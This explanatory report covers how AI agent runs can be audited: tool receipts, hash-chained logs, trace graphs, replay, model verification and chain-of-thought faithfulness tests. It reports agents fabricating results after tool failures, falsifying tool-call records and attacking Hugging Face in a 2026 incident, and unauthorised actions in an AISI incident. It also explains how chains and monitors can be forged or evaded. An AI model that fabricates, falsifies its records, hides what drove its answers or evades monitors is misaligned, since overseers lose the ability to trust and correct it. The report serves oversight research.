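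Language models acting as judges also missed most of an increase in wrong answers. In another experiment, Gurram secretly changed one input of the agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as another city. The software measured a rise in the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of three language models, shown the same answers and the task descriptions, found an increase of 2.5 percentage points.

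### When a tool fails

An agent can also mislead after a tool has run. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) on 30 tasks involving real files, databases, a local web server and a command line, and made a tool fail in one of nine ways. They counted any confident answer with wrong or unsupported values as a fabrication, a broader definition than Gurram's. Across 2,100 runs, the fabrication rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and between 19% and 26% for the other three.

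The type of failure affected the fabrication rate more than the choice of model did. Runs ended in fabrication 38.3% of the time when a tool returned only part of the data without an error message, and 15.3% of the time when the system denied permission. In 78.1% of the runs where permission was denied, the agent admitted that it could not get the data or gave no result. To check that the returned content was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail in different ways. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

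Agents that kept retrying a visibly failing call fabricated less often. When the fault was permanent, they fabricated in 20.7% of runs with at most one retry and 7.0% of runs with three or more. Only 10.9% of the runs with three or more retries reached the right answer, but 82.2% failed honestly. This is a correlation, and retrying may just be a sign that the agent had noticed the problem. The finding also doesn't cover partial data, where no visible failure prompted a retry. When a tool returned partial or corrupted data, agents repeated the call more than once in only 55 of 609 runs, too few to show whether doing so helps.

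Partial data is harder for an auditor to detect than an invented tool call, because the agent's report can match the log. If the database had returned only six of the 12 invoices, the agent could have added them correctly and reported that the supplier was well within the cap. The query, the six invoices and the sum would all match the log.

Kaynar and colleagues encountered this problem when they added a monitor that checked answers against the tool outputs and intervened after visible errors. The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the data was partial. An auditor would need a record of how many invoices the database should have returned.

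### Signed tool receipts

A receipt system automates the comparison between an agent's claims and the harness's records. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes one in which the harness issues a receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the number of results, selected facts from the output, the time, the duration, and hashes of the request and the output. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and practically any change to the data produces a different hash. The harness signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.

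In the invoice example, the check would work as follows:

1. The employee asks whether the invoices exceeded the cap.
2. The harness runs each tool call and stores a signed receipt. The receipt for the program runner includes the total, €262,400.
3. The harness gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.
4. The model writes its answer and tags each factual claim as, for example, a tool result or an inference. It also names the receipt behind the claim.
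5. Checking software looks up each receipt, verifies its signature and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.
6. The employee sees the answer with a label showing how well the receipts support it.

If the program never ran, the model has no receipt to cite. It could make up an identifier, but the software would find no match. Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed responses. Of these, 1,200 contained a planted falsehood, 200 of each type.

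| Planted falsehood | How it might look in the example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | "The program returned €262,400", when no program ran | 94.2% |
| A false report of finding nothing | "There are no invoices for 2025" | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | "The total is €226,400" | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | "There are 11 invoices" | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool result | "The database shows that the supplier overcharged on purpose" | 82.3% |
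| A source the agent never opened | A link to a web page about the supplier | 78.4% |

The check added less than 15 milliseconds per response and wrongly flagged 4% of the 600 clean responses. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, although the six rates average 87%. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones.

Most of this benefit comes from comparing the model's claims with records it did not write, which an ordinary harness log would also allow. The signature matters when other parties handle the receipt. Basu's printed signature formula covers the identifier, tool name, hashes and time, but not the result count or the extracted facts, although the text says that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Under that formula, someone could alter the count unnoticed unless the checker also had the original output, which the hash protects. The company that operates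 the harness holds the key and could forge a receipt, so protecting records against the company requires other measures.

Some false claims cannot be detected from receipts. A receipt is valid even if the database result was truncated or the database contains wrong figures. Basu also excludes errors of reasoning. For example, the system would not detect that the agent had compared a total including tax with a cap that excluded it. To detect an inference that the model presents as a tool result, the system relies partly on the model's own declarations, which it gives as tags. Models supplied the tags in about 85% to 92% of responses, and the system treats a response without them as unsupported.

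### From a long log to a path of evidence

A receipt helps with one claim about one tool call, but a conclusion may rest on dozens of calls scattered through a long log. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that lets a reviewer work backwards from the conclusion. Software first extracts the messages, tool calls, results and file references from the session in a fixed, repeatable way. A language model then groups these records into units of work, such as a command with its output, and the units into phases, such as inspecting data or checking results. The model also adds links showing, for example, that a step uses a file, produces a table or supports a claim.

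For the invoice answer, a reviewer could trace the €12,400 to the total, then to the program that produced it, the 12 invoices and the database query. The reviewer could also trace the cap to clause 7 and the contract search. At each step, the reviewer can open the original record.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on two sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In one, the agent added a function to a software library and reported a passing test run. The graph showed that the first version passed its tests, and that the agent then checked how to handle missing data, repaired the function and tested it again. The agent did not specify in its final message which test covered which behaviour, but a reviewer could see this in the graph.

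The paths are mostly inferred records, although the entries at the bottom are instrumented. Kim and colleagues warn that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the source records visible. *Graph of Trace* (2026), which presents a similar system for scientific agents, provides some evidence on accuracy. Experts judged 98% of the nodes and 96% of the links in its graphs correct. That system relies on the working agent to report its own steps, according to Kim and colleagues, whereas LEDGER reads the session's records.

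### Whether people audit better with such aids

Kim and colleagues did not test LEDGER on users, but studies suggest that similar displays help people follow a run. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people multiple-choice questions about what a coding agent had done and where it had gone wrong. With an interactive diagram, participants answered 95% of questions correctly and took an average of 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the ordinary log. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar gain in accuracy in a study of eight people, from 80% with a standard dashboard to 93% with a new display.

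Judging whether the agent's answer is right appears to be harder. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the second study, participants recognised only 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the displays. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

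The third study tested a display that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%, and participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6). The study had few participants, so these figures are rough, but they give reason to doubt that a clearer trace alone makes people better auditors.

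Such displays can repeat the agent's false claims. In the third study, if the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the new display showed a green tick beside it. In the first study, one participant asked the agent to add food to an online shopping cart. The text trace showed three items added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

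## Whether a run can be reconstructed afterwards

The participant who believed the text trace could have found the error by looking at the shopping cart. An auditor working weeks later usually has only the stored trace. Someone may have changed it since the run, or the harness may have written a false or incomplete record. Cryptography is good at revealing later changes, but it does little against a record that was wrong from the start.

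### Integrity and hash chains

Integrity, one of the five conditions for an audit, is a record's protection against undetected changes after it is written. Nian and colleagues grade it from 0 to 3.

| Grade | How the system keeps the record | What someone with access could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | An ordinary file or database table | Change anything without leaving a sign |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | Alter the content of an entry |
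| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains a hash of the one before | Alter an entry and recompute all the later hashes |
| 3: signed | Entries or batches carry a digital signature | Forge entries, but only with the signing key |

As in the tool receipts, a hash serves as a fingerprint of the data. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft logging standard, gives the formula for a chain:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

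JCS is a set of rules for writing a record in one standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and "hex" means that the software writes the hash as 64 letters and digits. Each entry stores the hash of the entry before it, except the first, which leaves that field empty.

Here is a chain for the three tool calls in the example run, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

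| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contract search returned clause 7 | None | 3fa1 |
| 2 | The database returned 12 invoices, one of them for €31,400 | 3fa1 | 8c07 |
| 3 | The program returned €262,400 | 8c07 | e52b |

Suppose someone later changes €31,400 to €13,400 in entry 2. The invoices would then add up to €244,400, which is below the cap. The auditor's software checks the chain from the beginning:

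1. Entry 1 has no stored hash, as it should.
2. The software hashes entry 1 and gets 3fa1, which matches the value stored in entry 2.
3. It hashes the altered entry 2 and gets b94d. Entry 3 still contains 8c07, so this check fails.

The failure appears at entry 3, although the change was in entry 2. The auditor can tell from it that the two entries are no longer consistent, but not what the original amount was.

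A forger who can rewrite the whole file can repair the chain by putting b94d into entry 3. This changes the hash of entry 3, but no later entry stores the old hash, so every check passes. The invoices would no longer match the program's total, though a careful forger would change the total too. For the same reason, a chain alone does not protect its last entry, and someone could delete entry 3 and the remaining checks would still pass.

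The remedy is to protect the latest hash from the forger, by giving a copy to another organisation or by signing it. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In Sharif's draft, signatures are optional, and the agent signs with its own key. As with the tool receipts, a company that controls the key could still forge entries.

### Records that were wrong from the start

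A hash chain still verifies if its entries were false when they were written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding harness, and then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

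Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with the unmodified harness, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Every entry in such a record is true, and nothing in it shows that calls are missing. Of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues examined, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

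Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks. In all of them, only the harness writes the record, and none keeps anything an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They call such a record hearsay, after the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove that conduct.

To test what readers can learn from records of runs, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses attempt 14 coding tasks and gave the records to three language models and a group of volunteers. The models named the fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. They did much worse at detecting tampering when the researchers removed, changed or added one item in each of 115 records and asked whether anyone had altered them.

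| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Omissions made by the harness were even harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest records, so its verdicts were no help in telling the two apart. Invented sentences were easier to detect. When asked directly, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 and DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 11.

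Dai and colleagues propose checking the harness's record against a separate log that the harness cannot write to. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so they placed independent software at both points. It logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file that changed. Software then compared the log with the harness's record. Items found only in the log had been left out of the harness's record, and items found only in the harness's record had been invented or rewritten.

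In the cleanest test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the comparison rules before producing any of the records. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. Among the 84 unaltered records, the check for inventions and rewrites flagged none, and the check for omissions correctly flagged 15 in which SWE-agent had dropped calls. An earlier test covered 115 altered records in five formats, and the table includes its results by type of alteration.

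| What happens to the record | What can expose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The harness leaves out a message | The log of model traffic | 43 of 44 found |
| The harness adds a message the model never sent | The log of model traffic | 38 of 43 found |
| The harness changes a message | The log of model traffic | 28 of 28 found |
| The harness reports a failed test as passed, to the model as well as in the record | The log of programs run | 11 of 11 found |
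| The harness changes the last tool output, which never goes back to the model | The log of programs run, which holds only the exit code | Content not checked |
| The operator rewrites the ledger | The model provider's own copy of each call | All 708 copies matched the ledger |

That earlier test is weaker evidence on false alarms. The comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records with the exceptions Dai and colleagues had named in advance, and the number fell to one only after they added more exceptions.

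They also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to write additions that would escape detection. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. After a one-line fix, all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

The ledger would not settle every dispute about the invoice run. When the harness gave false information to both the model and the record, an exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, revealed it. But a database query exits successfully whether it returns six invoices or 12. If the harness dropped six invoices before passing the result to the model, the model traffic and the harness's record would agree and the exit code would look normal, so an auditor would need the database's own log to detect the omission.

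### What to record inside the harness

A second writer guards against falsified or careless logging by the harness. Shah and Kathrotia instead assume that the harness logs accurately and ask what it should record. They propose that it write a hash-chained entry whenever information moves between the model's input, the stored history, long-term memory and the outside world, and they identify eight such transfers.

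| Transfer | What the harness should record |
|---|---|
| Observation: content from a tool enters the model's input | Its source, trust level and hash, and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly: the harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | Hashes of each, and which memories it admitted |
| Compaction: a summary replaces older text | Which identifiers and user constraints survived, with a pointer to the full text |
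| Memory write: the agent saves something for later runs | The writer, the source and any check of its truth |
| Consolidation: the harness merges memories | The original entries, and any it revoked |
| Action: the agent uses a tool | The request, the approval, how often that approval has been used, and the time |
| Rollback: the harness restores an earlier state | Which saved versions it restored, including the state of the server running the model |
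| Delegation: the agent gives a task to another agent | The task, the permissions passed on and the result |

An ordinary log of tool calls covers only part of this list. For example, if compaction had removed the employee's instruction to exclude tax, the tool calls would look normal but the comparison with the cap would be wrong.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the scheme on 240 runs, half of them with a planted fault. They detected 16.7% of the faults from a log of tool calls alone. From the full transfer records, they detected 98.3% with no false alarms, and identified the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of cases. The records were designed to catch the kinds of faults that were planted, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Writing an entry took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. These times exclude checks that need a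 model, such as whether a paraphrased constraint still means the same thing. Entries averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte for a thousand transfers, but the full documents and transcripts need separate storage.

### Draft standards for agent records

Auditors could compare logs more easily if different companies used the same format. Two proposals published in 2026 are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. Neither draft is a standard. The March version of Sharif's draft expired on 29 September 2026, and the May version of *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) expired on 19 November.

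Sharif requires each entry to identify the agent and its version, the session, the time, the type of action and the outcome, and to link to the previous entry. For privacy, the log holds hashes of requests and results instead of the originals. Someone who still has the 12 invoices can use the hash to prove that these were the ones the agent received, but nobody can recover the invoices from the hash. If the company has to delete an entry, it leaves a marker in its place that keeps the chain intact. The mandatory fields do not include who approved an action, so a log with only those fields would not show whether a manager had approved the invoice query.

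Kuehlewind and Birkholz focus more on who keeps the records. In their design, the user's software, the agent and every outside service each record their part of an interaction, and a shared identifier links the entries. For the invoice run, the database would keep its own record of the query, which could show whether it had returned all 12 invoices. The audit store is separate from the agent because an agent's records of itself are not enough to bind it in a dispute with a third party.

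The draft offers two optional protections. Attestation is a verifiable statement about the software and settings in use when a system produced a record. A transparency log is an append-only public or shared register that issues a receipt for each entry. This prevents anyone from later denying that a record existed or showing different auditors different histories. A receipt does not establish that the record is accurate.

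### The cost of logging, and recovery without logs

These measures should slow a company's agents only slightly. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the company's rules and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, the three tool calls in the invoice run would take about 25 milliseconds longer in total, while a single response from a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. Much of the delay probably comes from the checks, since Shah and Kathrotia cite another system that adds hash-chained entries in about 48 microseconds each.

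Speed is therefore a weak reason not to log. Aegis also wrongly blocked or held up 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which would be a nuisance when an agent makes many calls. Its records identify what carried out an action better than they identify the chain of people and agents behind it.

When logs are missing, the text itself may still hold some information about which agent was responsible. Nian and colleagues describe implicit execution tracing, in which each agent's choice of tokens follows a slight statistical pattern set by a secret key. An auditor with the keys can look for these patterns in a document that several agents wrote together. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, its attribution score fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Other methods scored at most 4.2%, but if the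 score is simply the share of correct attributions, random guessing among four to six agents would do about as well as implicit execution tracing.

This works only if the company has prepared for it, because the agents have to embed the patterns while they write. It also recovers only who wrote which passage, so an auditor of the invoice run could not use it to find out whether the database query had taken place or a manager had approved it.

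### Replaying a run

A reviewer can also run the agent again and compare the two runs. Replay works well for the parts that ordinary software carried out. The program in step 7 will return €262,400 every time it adds the same 12 amounts. The database query may return different results if the supplier has since sent a correction, but the harness can feed the recorded results back to the model instead of repeating the query.

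The model's own steps are harder to repeat, partly because the model picks each token by a random draw. An operator can remove this source of variation by reusing the same random numbers or always taking the most probable token.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server that runs a language model handles many customers' requests together and may arrange the arithmetic differently depending on how many requests there are. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and all the later text then builds on a different token.

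Data left in a server's cache can also change the result. Servers cache some of the activations they compute to save time. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven open-weight model families in which an agent abandoned a line of work and the harness removed it from the input, but the server kept the cached data. The leftover data changed the agent's decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed every case. An auditor who replayed an accurate record of the input on a clean server could therefore get a different decision.

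Repeatable inference, where the same input always gives the same output, is possible in principle. The operator has to use the same weights, software and type of chip, fix the random numbers, and perform the arithmetic in an order that doesn't depend on other customers' requests. The last requirement slows inference, because the server can no longer use the fastest arrangement for its current load. The operator also has to keep old models and software available for as long as someone might want an audit. For the logs required by the EU AI Act, that would mean at least six months.

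Even a perfect replay only confirms that the recorded input leads to the recorded output. If inference isn't repeatable, a single replay that gives a different answer proves little, and an auditor would have to run the model many times to see whether the original answer was typical.

### Verifying which model produced an output

Replay also requires the auditor to know which model to run. In the example, the company reaches the model over the internet, so the model name in the trace is only what the developer declared. A provider could substitute a cheaper model or a compressed version of the same one without the company noticing. Three methods can test whether the named model is the one that ran.

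To use cryptographic proofs, the provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a fingerprint that does not reveal them. For each answer, it then computes a proof that these weights and this input produce this output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the provider. The provider does most of the extra computation, because it has to prove a very long series of arithmetic operations as well as perform them. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, and the amount grows with the size of the model and the length of the text. Proofs are therefore better suited to a few disputed answers than to everything an agent writes.

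Hardware attestation takes much less computation. A chip with a built-in secret key measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement. If the measurement also covers the weights, a customer can compare it with the model's published fingerprint. The chip performs the usual calculations at close to its usual speed, with some extra work to encrypt data on the way in and out. The operator needs suitable chips and has to maintain the system, and the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering.

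In a spot check, an auditor who has the weights re-runs a sample of answers. The auditor feeds each recorded input and output into the model and checks whether it would plausibly have chosen those tokens, allowing for rounding. The model can process a finished text in a single pass, so checking an answer usually takes less computation than writing it. Checking 1% of the answers would therefore add at most about 1% to the computing bill. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 300 answers, a random 1% sample would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to 26% for 30 answers and to 1% for a single disputed answer, unless the auditor picks that answer deliberately. A rounding allowance that is too large could also let a slightly compressed model pass.

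Spot checks are easiest with open-weight models. For a hosted model, the developer would have to give an auditor access to the weights or do the checking itself. The stored messages that Dai and colleagues retrieved from the provider can't replace these checks, because they confirm what the provider received and sent but not which weights produced the replies.

### Two investigations in 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 put investigators in the position of auditors. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI let outside investigators from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research examine the records on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the limits of their evidence.

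The investigators had much more data than a customer would. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack, and they reconstructed the main sequence of events. Because the messages and transcripts were separate records, METR could check one against the other by taking 100 messages and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this, the investigators estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

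Most transcripts had small gaps, and none included the times of individual actions. METR reconstructed approximate times and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why.

Agents had falsified tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have exposed the falsified records, because they were already false when the system wrote them. METR also could not rule out that agents had deleted or edited messages. By the time OpenAI copied the message store on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR saw no successful deletion and thought significant alteration unlikely.

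METR could not replay the main model's runs because OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model after the incident. METR therefore could not test how the model would have behaved with different instructions.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found no case of its analysis agents lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

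The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated an incident in its own testing. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), a general security monitor detected unusual network traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the test runs within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of them. They attributed 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the actions also left traces outside AISI's own systems, on the software-sharing site GitHub.

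AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, and described the evidence so far as mixed. A complete list of the agent's actions would not settle this, since an agent could take the same actions under either belief. The model's reasoning might help, but the reasoning quoted in a figure from the technical report, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), is labelled as summarised. The label does not establish whether AISI had the full text.

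## Whether stated reasoning reflects the computation

Even the full text of the agent's reasoning would help answer AISI's question only if it reflected what led the agent to act. Researchers test whether reasoning text does this by changing a model's input, reasoning or weights and measuring the effect on the answer, but they disagree about what the results mean.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

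*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the faithfulness of an explanation, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people.

A harder version of the invoice question shows the difference. Suppose one of the 12 invoices, for €31,400, is for work done in December 2024, and clause 7 does not specify whether the cap applies to the date of the work or the date of the invoice. The total is €262,400 with this invoice, which is over the cap, and €231,000 without it, which is within the cap. The employee adds to the question, "I think this supplier overcharges us." The agent counts the invoice and writes that it does so because the invoice is dated 2025.

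If the remark changed the decision, the stated reason is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful reason would have been "the employee distrusts this supplier, so I will count the invoice", though no manager would have accepted it.

Whether reasoning is correct is a separate question from whether it reflects the computation. If the model miscalculates the difference as €13,400 in its reasoning and reports that figure, the reasoning is wrong but accurately shows where the answer came from. An answer can also be right when the text leaves out the computation behind it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. Barez and colleagues count reasoning as faithful only if it is also procedurally correct, so they would class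 the €13,400 slip as unfaithful. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, an auditor can assess faithfulness and correctness separately.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted nouns and verbs more convincing and so get better at spotting wrong answers, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works.

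### Three claims about the text

Someone who calls a chain of thought faithful may be making any of three claims:

- **Completeness:** the text lists every factor that mattered to the answer.
- **Cause:** the answer depended on the text.
- **Description:** the steps in the text correspond to steps inside the model.

Stated reasoning can cause an answer while omitting something that influenced it. For example, the remark about overcharging might lead the model to write an argument for counting the invoice that never mentions the remark, and that argument might then lead it to the answer. The reasoning could also list every factor that mattered but have no effect, if the model had already reached its answer before writing the reasoning.

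Each behavioural test bears mainly on one of these claims.

| Test | In the example | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Add the remark about overcharging and see whether the reasoning mentions it | Completeness |
| Truncation | Stop the reasoning after the cap and ask for the answer | Cause |
| Corruption | Change the cap in the reasoning to €270,000 | Cause |
| Paraphrase | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning | Cause, by separating content from wording |
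| Unlearning | Train the model to find one step less likely, then ask again | Description, in part |

### Planting a hint

For the invoice question, the hint test would run as follows:

1. The researcher asks the question without the remark. The agent leaves out the doubtful invoice and answers that the supplier is within the cap.
2. The researcher adds the remark. The agent now counts the invoice and answers that the supplier is over the cap.
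3. The researcher checks whether the reasoning in the second run acknowledges the remark.

A single changed answer could be due to chance, so researchers test hundreds of questions and report how often the reasoning mentions the hint when the answer has changed.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues, describes an early version of the test. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position in new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and supported whichever answer the model had picked. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that Turpin's team compared similar cases but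 did not alter the reasoning. Their result rules out the possibility that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning, but it does not show how much the reasoning contributes.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they used six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints behind its answers 25% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

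Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion, a supposed earlier answer by the model, or leaked grading information. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in these cases acknowledged the hint. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young found that a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

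Someone who sees only the answer learns much less than someone who also sees the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

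For GPT-OSS-120B, the keywords appeared in the reasoning in 93% of cases and never in the answer. Keyword matching is crude, however, because the list included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in thousands of tokens of reasoning without referring to a hint. The matches also do not establish that a model knowingly concealed anything.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), which covers 11 models and more than 9,000 cases, reports that models almost never mentioned hints unprompted but, when asked, acknowledged noticing them. Requiring models to report hints also led to reports of hints that were not there.

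None of these rates applies to the leading models of December 2026. Outsiders running the hint test on those models could use only summaries of the reasoning.

### Changing the written reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They used a model with 175 billion weights and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The samples averaged four sentences.

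In the truncation test, researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence in turn and prompted the model for an answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three probably made no difference. In the corruption test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose the nearest wrong option.

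The results varied greatly by task. The scores in the table are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where Lanham and colleagues intervened.

| Task | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Truncation score | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28%, 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42%, 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Mixed exam questions (MMLU) | 68%, 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
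| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96%, 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model hardly used its reasoning on the easy science questions, probably because it could answer them without it. It relied on its reasoning for the logic questions, even though the reasoning barely improved its accuracy. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. A more capable model may therefore be more likely to write reasoning that it does not need.

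Two further tests checked whether the reasoning text helped the model in hidden ways. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over answering without reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from the extra computation that more tokens allow. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged on most tasks, which is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words.

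These tests can underestimate the role of the text, because a model may recover the altered information from elsewhere. If a researcher changed the cap to €270,000 in the agent's reasoning, the agent might still answer that the supplier was over the cap, because its input would still contain clause 7 with the right figure. The tests also reveal little about whether the text describes the model's computation. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model used that sentence, but the original sentence may not have described anything that happened inside the model before it was written.

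### Making the model unlearn a step

A model can also restore missing information from its weights, so Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the weights. They had a model write its reasoning and split the text into sentences. For each sentence, they trained a separate copy of the model to unlearn it by making the sentence's content words less likely. They then asked each copy the original question and told it to answer without writing any reasoning. If unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer, they counted the reasoning as faithful.

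The procedure needs controls, because training that damages the whole model would also change its answers. Tutek and colleagues found that the copies still gave the same answers to at least 94.8% of other questions on average, and that their scores on a general exam barely changed. Across four small models and four sets of questions, they found faithful reasoning in 22% to 71% of the cases they could test.

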